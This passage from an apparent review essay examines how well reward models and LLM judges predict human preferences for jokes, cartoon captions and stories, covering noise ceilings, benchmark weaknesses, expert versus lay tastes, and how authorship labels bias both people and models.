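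Average ratings can be stable even when individual raters disagree this much. If we treat 0.12 as the average correlation between two raters, the formula above gives 20 × 0.12 / (1 + 19 × 0.12), or about 0.73. This is the correlation we should expect between the average of 20 raters and the average of 20 new ones. Bruder and colleagues report a similar pattern from earlier work on pop singers, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16 but the average ratings from German and American listeners correlated highly.

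Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree with each other, but not how consistently each person rates the same jokes a week later. It therefore can't separate disagreement due to personal taste from disagreement due to noise. This distinction matters a great deal for personal reward models because they can only help with differences in taste.

People may agree more about narrower qualities. Spangher and colleagues studied concepts that one language model can't easily convey to another in words, such as "comic voice", and found moderate to high human agreement on 76% of them. So two readers could recognize the same comic voice in a sketch even if only one of them finds it funny.

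### The noise ceiling

Suppose 70% of an audience prefer joke A to joke B, and a model has to predict the choice of one person picked at random. If the model has no information about that person, the noise ceiling (the highest accuracy it can expect) for that pair is 70%, which it reaches by always predicting A.

If 70% of people find joke A funnier than joke B, two people picked at random both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. A model that has learned only which joke is more popular will match a random person 70% of the time, so "human-level agreement" is an easier standard to meet than it sounds.

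In *HumorRank* (2026), a ranking of language models by how funny their jokes are, three master's students compared 90 pairs of jokes about news headlines, chosen so that both jokes in a pair were funny. There was no significant difference between how often two of the students agreed with each other and how often they agreed with an LLM judge (p = 0.808). With so few pairs, the test could easily miss a real difference, but even an exact tie would only show that the judge predicts one student's choices about as well as the other student does.

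Researchers usually know how often raters agree and want to work out the ceiling. This can't be done exactly. If raters agree 58% of the time, every pair may be split 70–30, in which case the ceiling is 70%. But perhaps raters are unanimous on 16% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, and then the ceiling is only 58%. In general, if raters agree on a share a of pairs, the ceiling lies between a and

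(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

For the New Yorker captions, Zhou and colleagues report that two of their five experts, picked at random, agreed on 77% of the pairs that readers ranked far apart and on 68% of the closer pairs. By this formula, the ceiling for predicting a random expert's choice is between 77% and 87% for the distant pairs and between 68% and 80% for the closer ones. A model that scored 80% on the distant pairs could therefore be close to the ceiling or about seven points below it.

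### Averages and easy pairs

The accuracy ceiling rises if the model has to predict a majority vote instead of a single vote. In the 70–30 example, A wins 78% of the time among three random raters and about 98% of the time among 25. A model that always picks A is therefore about 98% accurate at predicting the majority of 25 raters, although 30% of people still prefer the other joke.

Averaging thus gives a model a much steadier target to learn from, but the average may not match anyone's taste. Suppose 60% of people prefer short jokes to long ones, 60% prefer puns to slapstick and 60% prefer dark jokes to gentle ones, all independently. A model trained on majority preferences will favor short, dark puns, but only about 22% of people (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) have all three preferences. With ten such preferences, the figure would be about 0.6%.

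Dropping contested pairs raises accuracy too. Suppose raters split 90–10 on half of a benchmark's pairs and 55–45 on the other half. A perfect model would match 72.5% of individual votes, but it would match 90% if the researchers dropped the close pairs. Both *Beyond Correctness* and Fein and colleagues filter their pairs in ways that favor clear wins. This makes sense for training because the label on a 55–45 pair is close to random, but it makes the test easier than many real uses, such as choosing among a comedy writer's ten best lines, where most pairs are close.

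### Where reward models meet disagreement

It is hard to tell a divisive joke from a mediocre one with only three ratings. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 25 independent ratings of each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, many of them for creative writing. They also collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and on some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

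Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. For the ordinary language models, the score was based on the probability the model assigned to the answer. They repeated the comparison on answers that people rated as similarly good, and on the answers people disagreed about most. They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is zero when everybody gives the same rating and highest when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. The correlations between model scores and average human ratings fell substantially in both cases.

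They worry that if people like two answers equally on average but a reward model scores one much higher, a chatbot trained on those scores will learn to favor that answer for no good reason.

Some of the fall would happen with any predictor, however good. Answers of similar quality leave less variation to predict, and an average of 25 ratings is uncertain. If individual marks scatter by about a point, the average has a standard error of 0.2, so a gap of 0.1 between two answers could easily reverse with 25 new raters. The averages of the most divisive answers also can't differ much, because marks spread evenly over a five-point scale must average close to 3. To check, one could divide the 25 raters into two groups and measure how well one group's averages predict the other's on these same answers. If that correlation fell just as sharply, the models would not be the cause of the fall.

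The paper is better known for claiming that different language models give strikingly similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, but their objections do not concern the human ratings.

### Models of groups and individuals

Pluralists propose a separate score for each group or person. A developer can group people by their past ratings. To score jokes for individuals, the developer can train one model on everyone's ratings and, during training, fit a short list of numbers for each person that adjusts the model's scores for them.

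Leder and colleagues' figures suggest how much a model could gain in principle by learning personal taste. We can leave out how generously each person rates overall, because it doesn't affect how they rank the items. Of the remaining variance in ratings of abstract art, shared taste makes up about 19%, private taste 55% and noise 27%. A model that captured shared taste perfectly would correlate with one person's ratings at about 0.43, the square root of the shared part. If it also captured that person's private taste perfectly, the correlation would be 0.86. For faces, the correlations would be 0.71 and 0.89. Personal models can therefore help most where people agree least, provided the disagreement reflects taste rather than noise.

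Each newcomer to Jester rated the same ten jokes, and even this little data improved predictions of how they would rate other jokes. One method, the group approach, used the ratings to place people on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into cells and predicted that newcomers would rate further jokes as others in their cell had. Another averaged the ratings of the 80 people whose ratings of the ten jokes were most similar to the newcomer's. Both reduced the error from 20.3% of the scale, when personal taste was ignored, to 18.7%, an improvement of about 8%. Using only the most similar person raised the error to nearly 24%, because one person's ratings are so noisy.

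An 8% improvement from ten ratings is modest but useful, and it is some evidence that the disagreement isn't all noise. But part of the improvement may have nothing to do with humor. People who rate everything low will tend to have neighbors who do the same, and this alone would improve the predictions. Goldberg and colleagues also couldn't find an intuitive way to interpret their map's two dimensions in terms of humor, so groups with similar ratings may exist even if no one can say what they have in common.

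Jester's methods have a more basic limitation as reward models. They ignore the text of each joke and can only predict ratings for jokes that other people have already rated. A reward model has to score new jokes, so it needs to learn from the text what a person's favorites have in common, which probably takes more data.

Suppose that someone picks wordplay over slapstick 70% of the time. After ten comparisons between the two, there is still a 15% chance that wordplay hasn't won a majority. After 25 comparisons, the chance is below 2%. But a sense of humor presumably involves many such preferences, some of which depend on each other. Pooling data across people reduces the number of comparisons each person has to make, since a model can learn from everyone that wordplay and slapstick are worth distinguishing and then only has to estimate each new person's preference between them. The average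 Jester visitor rated 46 jokes, so people will supply a fair number of ratings if they enjoy the task.

Asking people to describe their preferences would be much cheaper. Personas barely improved the caption rankings, but they described only a general type of reader, and a more exact description might work better. Zhou and Li's benchmark, RMGAP, tests something close to this. Each request states what the user wants, and exactly one of four answers fits. Of 24 reward models, the best at comparing pairs chose the fitting answer over an alternative 70% of the time. The best at choosing among all four was right 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

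The wording of the request also affected the rankings more than it should. Zhou and Li wrote each request in three ways that meant the same thing. The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings only 58% of the time. A much larger language model, asked to rank all four at once, was almost as accurate but did so only 16% of the time. If a user's score for a joke changes because they described their taste in slightly different words, the score isn't a very good measure of their taste.

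RMGAP provides less evidence about how well reward models would serve actual people. Researchers checked only a fifth of the machine-written items by hand. The answers also differ mainly in style, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to predict which of two jokes anyone would laugh at.

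## How well reward models match the people they were trained on

The New Yorker's caption contest allows a fairly direct test of a humor score. Readers have rated captions for hundreds of cartoons, so researchers can train a model on some contests and compare its predictions with readers' ratings on the rest.

### From readers' votes to a ranking

The magazine receives more than 6,000 captions for each cartoon, far more than any reader would rate. A website shows readers one caption at a time, using a bandit algorithm, which shows promising captions more often. Each caption's average rating determines its rank. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* reports about 445,000 ratings per contest, or roughly 73 per caption.

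With this many ratings, the noise ceiling for predicting which of two captions the crowd preferred should be close to 100% when they rank far apart. However, a low-ranked caption in these tests is not necessarily bad, since 1,000th place out of 6,000 is still in the top sixth.

Hessel and colleagues built the first large benchmark from the contest in 2022 and 2023. They paired successful captions with unsuccessful ones for the same cartoon, and kept the editors' finalists separate from the captions that readers had rated highest. Given written descriptions of the cartoons and five solved examples, GPT-4 picked the readers' favorite in 73.3% of pairs and the editors' in 68.2%. Three people, two of them co-authors, did better on the readers' favorites (83.7%) but slightly worse on the editors' (64.6%).

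GPT-3 scored 55.1% on the readers' favorites when given five examples, and 64.8% after fine-tuning (further training) on the contest. These models are long out of date, but this result anticipated later work.

### Training on the crowd's choices

Zhou and colleagues randomly split 379 cartoon caption contests into 279 for training and 100 for testing. For each training cartoon, they made ten pairs of captions ranked far apart and ten pairs ranked closer together. The resulting 5,580 pairs are a small preference dataset. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to pick the caption that readers had ranked higher.

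| | Top ten against about 1,000th | Thirties against just past 300th |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on votes | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on votes, with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average of five experts | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The votes account for most of the improvement. Explanations from OpenAI's o1-preview model of why each caption might be funny added about three points, and better descriptions of the cartoons added about one. The researchers corrected errors in nearly a quarter of the machine-written descriptions, including a snake described as a turtle.

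Explanations helped only when they were good. In a test without fine-tuning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73% to 76% with o1-preview's explanations but fell to 71% with its own.

Telling the model whose taste to imitate helped much less. The best of nine personas, a female lawyer in her fifties who had grown up in New York with the magazine, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5%. The test used only 200 pairs, so a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. Asking GPT-4o to imagine being Bob Mankoff did not change its accuracy. Every persona lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, although one raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 74%.

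The paper doesn't make clear how much fine-tuning helped. The 67.3% in the table is for a prompt that already included the best persona, five examples and o1-preview's explanations. What looks like the same set-up scored 76.5% in the persona test. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, and Zhou and colleagues don't reconcile the figures. Training on votes may have added about 15 points or only about 6, depending on which score is the right baseline.

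The results are less impressive on the closer pairs, where the fine-tuned model was wrong more than a third of the time. Both captions in these pairs finished in roughly the top 5% of entries, so choosing between them is probably closer to what a comedy writer does with decent drafts. Readers' average ratings are also closer together for these pairs, so some of the labels may be wrong, but I doubt this explains most of the errors.

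### The comparison with experts

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their model performs at the level of human experts. They recruited five well-known figures in the caption contest world, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts, and showed them two pairs of captions for each of 50 cartoons. They then measured how often the experts' choices matched the readers' ranking.

The experts were asked to pick the funnier caption, without being asked to guess which one readers had preferred. The model was trained on thousands of the readers' verdicts to predict their preferences, and the experts had no such training. An expert with excellent but unusual taste would do badly on this test, while someone with no sense of humor who had studied the voting records might do well. The result therefore shows that the model predicts this crowd's preferences about as well as the experts' own preferences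 match them. A fairer test would let the experts study past results and then ask them to predict the votes.

The paper also contradicts itself about the best expert, Mankoff. According to the note to its main results table, the model outperforms him, but according to the text, it falls slightly short. The scores support the text, with 82.4% for the model and 85.3% for Mankoff, though the gap is within the margin of error. Mankoff's score is puzzling, because a score on 50 pairs has to be a multiple of 2%.

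The results in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026), which Mankoff also co-authored, make experts look much less like a fixed standard. Vural and colleagues built similar pairs from 35 cartoons. One professional captionist agreed with the crowd on 60% of the distant pairs and 40% of the closer ones, while non-experts agreed with it on about 55% and 52%. OpenAI's o3 scored 69% on the distant pairs, the same as its predecessor o1 had scored in the earlier study, so the new pairs were probably not much harder. The choice of experts may matter more than the difficulty of the pairs. Vural and colleagues attribute the captionist's low scores to experts looking for originality and craft, while the crowd prefers accessible jokes.

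The same captionist scored 100% on pairs from the older benchmark by Hessel and colleagues, which feature contest finalists. This may reflect a shared professional standard, but someone who follows the contest closely could also remember the finalists, because the magazine publishes them.

Vural and colleagues also trained their own models, first on podcasts, commentaries and books about caption writing, then on worked examples of how to interpret a cartoon, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. Their largest model rose from 55.6% to 76.1% on the older benchmark, whose training portion had supplied the model's examples. On the new distant pairs it improved from 53.7% to 62.6%, but on the closer ones it scored only 50.9%, no better than guessing. Training a model to recognize finalists evidently doesn't teach it to tell which of two fairly good captions is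 better.

### Stories and upvotes

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from r/WritingPrompts, which extends the test to stories averaging 550 words. It has 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later stories. The best trained models agreed with the votes on 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge they tried.

Training made a much larger difference to small models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58% as an untrained judge, and a reward model built on a Llama model of the same size scored 78%. Writing out reasons before the verdict lowered the accuracy of the trained generative models to 72%, although explanations had helped with cartoons. This may be because a cartoon caption often contains a reference that the judge has to work out, whereas a story usually supplies its own context.

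The models learned from upvotes, which measure more than a story's quality. Fein and colleagues corrected for timing by requiring the winning story to be the newer one, and for length by removing pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Neither step removes the advantage of a prominent position or a familiar name, and they acknowledge that social dynamics and reputation still affect the votes.

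LitBench tested its filters by training small models on less carefully chosen data. A model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule leveled off at 65% on the LitBench test. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but no correction for length, reached 70%. A model trained on the much smaller LitBench training set did better than both. This is good evidence that the quality of labels can matter more than their number. However, the test pairs had passed through the same filters as the LitBench training pairs, which gave the model trained on those pairs an advantage. The comparison therefore can't show that the filtered votes are closer to literary quality.

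Fein and colleagues also examined what voters reward. They reduced the differences between paired stories to 32 features, had a language model describe each one, and fitted a simple formula that predicted the preferred story in 61.2% of held-out pairs. Characters' inner thoughts, commentary on the story itself, and witty or dark dialogue counted in a story's favor, while long passages of world-building counted against it. The researchers take this as a sign that the votes capture aspects of good writing, and some of the features support that reading. But the largest weight they list is against sustained first-person narration, which looks more like a preference of this forum than a general standard.

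### A test with new readers

Fein and colleagues then tested the reward model on people who had not supplied its training votes. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Forty-six crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the two stories, and 10 to 13 of them judged each pair. They chose the story the model had scored higher 56.4% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Fein and colleagues gave the split as 57% to 41% and also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

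This is a small advantage for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories. Even if all of the roughly 460 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be nearly five points either way, and judgements of the same pair are not independent.

The fall from 78% to 56.4% has several possible causes. The readers were new, and the stories came from language models instead of Reddit users. The study also counted individual choices, which are harder to predict than vote totals that combine many people's reactions. If the 64 stories for a prompt were much alike, even the best and worst might have been close in quality. Separating these explanations would require data on how often the crowd workers agreed and how well the model predicted their majority choice.

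### Newer scores on stories

LitBench remains difficult for more recent reward models. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly available reward models on it, which scored between 57% and 70%. The paper's method trains a generative reward model to write better critiques, guided by a small set of human-written ones. It reached 65.7% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 69.6% with a 12-billion-parameter one, about three points above the same models without the training.

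Li and colleagues included LitBench pairs in their training data, but mixed them with pairs about code, mathematics, safety and general assistance. This probably explains much of the gap between their model's score and the 78% that Fein and colleagues reached by training on the stories alone. One of Li and colleagues' comparison models was trained only on human critiques of general assistance, and its LitBench score fell from 67.0% to 63.8%, so training on human judgments is evidently not enough if those judgments are about something else.

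*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the best of four stories, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o scored 66.3%, and the paper's own reward model, StoryReward, scored 75.0%. If the three losing stories are equally likely to be chosen, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that a model with 75% accuracy on sets of four would have about 90% accuracy on pairs. This doesn't show that StoryReward is better than the LitBench models, because the two tests take their correct answers from different sources.

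In 509 of the 1,133 sets, the right answer is a story written by a person and the other three stories are by language models. Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators only to confirm it. For the remaining sets, four language models scored the stories. If the models disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories. Otherwise, people checked the models' ranking, which was kept if they couldn't decide.

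Recognizing human prose can therefore greatly raise or lower a model's score. A model that always rejected the human story and chose at random on the other sets would score about 14%, and one existing reward model scored 14.9%. By contrast, about 30,000 of StoryReward's roughly 100,000 training pairs trained it to prefer a human story to a version that a language model had deliberately made worse. Xia and colleagues found that StoryReward tends to choose stories with an unusual mixture of very short and very long sentences, and they suspect that it treats this trait of human writing as a sign of quality.

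StoryReward learned very little from readers' behavior. Only about 6,000 of its training pairs record that behavior, and they show which of two stories more people had read, which isn't quite the same as the one they preferred. When Xia and colleagues replaced these pairs with machine-written ones, accuracy fell only from 75.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could be chance.

A second test gives better evidence that people like the stories StoryReward chooses. Annotators ranked 16 machine-written stories for each of about 100 prompts, and StoryReward and other reward models each selected one story per prompt. In less than 30% of comparisons between StoryReward's pick and another model's, the annotators had ranked StoryReward's pick lower.

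### What held-out accuracy measures

Held-out accuracy is accuracy on examples that the developers kept out of training. Zhou and colleagues held out whole cartoons, and Fein and colleagues held out later stories. Their models could not have succeeded by memorizing the winners in the training data, so the votes must contain patterns that carry over to new work. However, the voters in training and testing came from the same communities. Because Fein and colleagues split the stories by date rather than by author, the same r/WritingPrompts writers could also appear in both sets.

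Accuracy alone doesn't show which patterns a model has learned. Hessel and colleagues trained one model on captions alone, with no information about the cartoons, and it still picked the readers' favorite 59.4% of the time and the editors' 64.5%. The three people who could see the cartoons matched the editors at almost exactly the same rate. Most of these jokes depend on the picture, so the model presumably relied on something else, such as phrasing or polish. Zhou and colleagues don't report a similar test of their fine-tuned model, so it is unclear how much of its 82.4% accuracy depends on understanding the joke.

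How useful a given accuracy is also depends on the choice being made. Suppose an editor has four captions, readers would clearly prefer one, and the model scores the other three equally. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a model with 82.4% pairwise accuracy would pick the favorite about 61% of the time. At the 63.2% accuracy that Zhou and colleagues measured on closer pairs, it would pick the favorite about 36% of the time, compared with 25% for picking at random.

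## Whether the scores hold for other people and other material

Reward models are mostly used on new kinds of writing and for readers who took no part in their training. Accuracy can fall because the material or the readers are different, and a single lower accuracy figure isn't enough to tell which caused the drop.

### Competent writing and trained graders

*Beyond Correctness* tested reward models on 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts, in genres from poetry to product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% for serious errors or ignoring the request, and trained annotators graded the rest. The last two columns below are for the humor genre, which here mostly means internet slang, memes and fan fiction.

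| Reward model | Output | English | Chinese | English humor | Chinese humor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Number only | 46.8% | 53.5% | 55.1% | 52.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Number only | 62.6% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 54.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Number only | 53.1% | 52.0% | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Number only | 46.8% | 51.2% | 55.1% | 40.4% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasons first | 56.8% | 50.3% | 54.4% | 45.0% |
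| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasons first | 62.5% | 62.6% | 59.0% | 66.7% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasons first | 81.8% | 73.3% | 72.9% | 67.9% |

The models that output only a number averaged 52.7%, and fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%, both near random. Reward models that write out their reasons scored 81.8%, and the paper suggests that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

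The table doesn't support that contrast. The 81.8% is one reasoning model's score in one language. The other two reasoning models scored between 50% and 63%, though one of them is the same size as the top model and from the same series. RM-Mistral, which gives no reasons, did as well in English as the larger of the two lower-scoring reasoning models. Reasoning alone therefore can't explain the top model's score. The paper's text also gives 64.5% as the best Chinese score for a reasoning model, while its table gives 73.3%.

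AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have identical English scores in all eight genres, to the first decimal place. Two different models would almost never match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error. The paper's claim that larger models do no better relies partly on this row. Without the suspect row and AceMath's scores, which come from a model built for mathematics, the number-only scores average about 55%, which is still poor.

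The swings between genres are weaker evidence than they look. AceMath's worst result is 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which equals 2 right answers out of 11. Nearly all the other Chinese poetry scores are also multiples of one eleventh, which suggests the genre has only 11 pairs. Random guessing would score that low about 3% of the time, and the table of reward models has 112 genre scores, so one such result could be chance. The humor scores use more pairs, apparently about 200 in English and 100 in Chinese, but most are still close to guessing, and no LLM judge scored above 59% on English humor.

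The texts also differed in length, with the preferred English texts averaging 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A model that scored longer texts higher would have had an advantage, and we can't tell how much of the 81.8% came from that without a score for always picking the longer text.

Still, most off-the-shelf reward models barely matched these annotators' preferences, even when the gap in quality was fairly wide. The preferred English texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and the others 1.6, so a typical pair had one piece the annotators thought publishable and one they found predictable or formulaic. These models failed to transfer to this material, though they were trained mostly for other purposes.

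Some judges did worse than guessing. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on 42% of the Chinese pairs, and random guessing would almost never score that low over 600 pairs. Unless unusable answers counted as errors, o3 tended to prefer the item the annotators had graded lower.

### Unstable verdicts and stable disagreement

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer LLM judges, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, on 263 of these pairs. The judges scored between 51% and 64%, averaging 58%, and giving them written criteria made almost no difference to the average. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about six points either way. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures aren't an upper limit for LLM judges.

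Chen and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and the judges often changed their choice when the order changed. Kimi-K2.6 did so on 10.6% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62% and the older GPT-4o-mini on 78.7%. A judge that picks whichever text comes first is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on that pair regardless of the texts. Excluding those pairs therefore shows how accurate the judge was on the rest.

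DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a stable verdict on only 100 pairs and agreed with the annotators on 72 of them. Kimi-K2.6 gave a stable verdict on 235 pairs and agreed on 133, or 57%. Their overall scores are almost the same (58% and 56%), but they fail in different ways. Most of DeepSeek's verdicts depend on the order of the texts, though the stable ones are fairly good. Kimi's verdicts hold steady but often differ from the annotators', which could be a defensible difference in taste or a fixed bias, such as a preference for one style of formatting. Repeating the measurement would help a developer find the pairs on which DeepSeek's verdicts are more reliable, but it won't help with Kimi in either case.

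### Experts and ordinary readers

Even if Kimi disagrees with trained annotators, its judgments might still match those of other readers, because experts and ordinary readers sometimes want opposite things from a text.

The best-known example is poetry. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five poems it produced for each. Nature Asia's press release *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる* (2024) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,634 people tried to tell the imitations from real poems, and they judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the real ones. In the second, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who weren't told who wrote the poems rated the AI poems higher than the human ones.

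These were not poetry readers. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, points out that 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, finds the AI poems dreadful. One imitation of Allen Ginsberg calls art a beacon of hope "that helps us to cope and to cope". Almost all the poems are in regular rhyming stanzas, including the imitations of Whitman, and a crude rule based on stanza and rhyme would identify the author about 88% of the time. (One of the Chaucer "imitations" is just the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, so some of the credit for AI verse belongs to Chaucer.)

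Davis nevertheless accepts Porter and Machery's explanation that the AI poems are easier to understand, and thinks it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer a cheery, shallow poem. Davis also suspects that readers would have liked Kipling or Dorothy Parker more than the poets in the study, few of whom wrote for a mass audience. The result may therefore apply more to difficult poems than to human poems in general.

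Studies of fiction seem to contradict each other, and Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue in *The Reader is the Metric* that differences between readers explain why. They pooled 1,471 stories and 101 readers from five earlier projects. Business students preferred AI texts 58% of the time, literature students 23%, and two panels of literary experts 13% and 2%. Marco and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each reader, using 17 measurable features of the texts. The readers fell into two clusters. The mostly lay cluster put weight on readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, and the mostly expert cluster on rhythm, variety of themes and changes in emotional tone. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) also reports that readers' verdicts on very short Spanish fiction varied with their expertise and reading habits.

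The results are hard to pool because each group read different stories. The business students compared stories by a small language model with stories by average writers. The experts who almost never chose AI compared stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 with stories from The New Yorker. Anyone might have preferred the human stories in that comparison. Both groups would have to read the same texts to show whether their tastes differ.

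Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, came close to this. They asked 60 people and 60 language models for stories of about five sentences that used three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing served as the experts and rated all 431 usable stories. Ninety-six ordinary readers rated 273 of them, with five readers to a story, and three LLM judges rated the full set. Nobody told the experts who had written what. These are the average creativity ratings out of 5:

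| Judges | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Ordinary readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The experts and the ordinary readers have nearly opposite preferences. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then given one human story and one AI story, the experts would rate the human story higher about nine times out of ten, and the ordinary readers would rate the AI story higher more than eight times out of ten. A reward model that reproduced the ordinary readers' ratings perfectly would then agree with the experts on only about one such pair in five.

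The experts gave higher marks to stories that differed in meaning from the others written on the same words. Ordinary readers and LLM judges gave such stories lower marks and favored stories with more distinct words, which the AI stories had. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that untrained readers can mistake linguistic complexity for creativity. Another possible explanation is that the experts read all 431 stories, while each ordinary reader saw about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, and a person who reads all of them will get tired of it. Untrained readers might also have given the AI stories lower marks if they had read every story. The experts were also only two graduate students, which is a small sample of expert opinion.

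In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared passages by writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs with passages by three AI models. Each passage was up to 450 words long and imitated the style of a well-known author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and 516 other college-educated readers chose between a human passage and an AI one without knowing which was which.

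When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples, the MFA-trained readers thought the AI passage was better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. The MFA-trained readers therefore chose the human passage nearly three times as often as the AI one. The paper overstates this as a six- to eight-fold preference because its odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one, which in effect counts the same preference twice.

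Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the writers. The experts, who had disliked the earlier AI passages, now preferred the AI passage 58% of the time, and the general readers preferred it 70% of the time. Clichés explained part of the experts' earlier dislike, and fine-tuning removed many of them. The gap between experts and the public therefore changes with the passages being judged, so a developer couldn't measure it once and correct for it. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would have predicted the experts' preferences poorly for the first set of passages but suited both groups for the second.

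The general readers also agreed much less with one another. On writing quality in the first set, their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. If chance agreement is 50%, two general readers agreed on about 54% of pairs and two experts on about 71%. By the formula for the noise ceiling, the best possible accuracy for predicting one person's choice is then between 54% and 64% for the general readers and between 71% and 82% for the experts. A model's accuracy could therefore be ten points lower on general readers than on experts just because general readers disagree more.

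The experts' higher agreement doesn't show that they see quality better, since graduates of similar programs may simply share a schooling.

### What happens when readers know the author

All these readers judged unsigned texts, which audiences seldom do. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students poems without their authors' names, and the students judged several classics harshly. Davis quotes George Orwell's account, in which one student's verdict on Gerard Manley Hopkins is "Pish-posh!" The students also disliked John Donne's work, though Orwell assumed that most of them would have been in awe of his name if they had seen it.

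Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, measured how much such labels affect people's choices. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people and 13 language models chose the version that better fitted the named style, such as "Cockney" or "Science Fiction". Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table shows the share who chose GPT-4's version.

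| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 points and the models' choices by 34.3. The labels named Queneau, so some of the effect on people may be due to his fame rather than a preference for human authors. Haverals and Martin got a similar effect with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those only on language models.

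The models' written reasons changed along with their choices. One of the styles is the lipogram, here a text without the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. The models chose it 29% of the time with correct labels and 64% with swapped ones, and one model praised it for leaving out the letter. People's choices moved the other way, from 39% to 18%, but with only about 30 people in each group, the change could be chance. Models' explanations of their verdicts call for caution, because a model can give a fluent reason for a choice determined by the label.

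Labels also affect how people rate other art forms. Nature Asia reports that in Porter and Machery's study, people who believed a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had written it. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people rated 28 images with randomly assigned labels. The "AI-made" label lowered the ratings, most of all for how expensive and skillful an image seemed.

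Even without a label, readers can guess whether a text was written by AI. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), ten annotators working in several languages preferred the human text about half the time, and tended to prefer it when they could tell which it was. Ismayilzada and colleagues' two experts correctly told AI stories from human ones 94% of the time, so their low marks for AI stories may partly reflect a dislike of AI. That could explain some of the gap between experts and ordinary readers. But the ordinary readers were right 81% of the time and still gave the AI stories higher marks, so recognizing AI writing doesn't always lead people to mark it down.

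A reader's judgment of a passage may not be more accurate when they don't know who wrote it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes writers who learned that a passage they had preferred came from AI. Some began to doubt their criteria for good writing, and some decided that writing matters more for its process and intention than for the beauty of the result. This could be rationalization or a considered view about what makes writing valuable.

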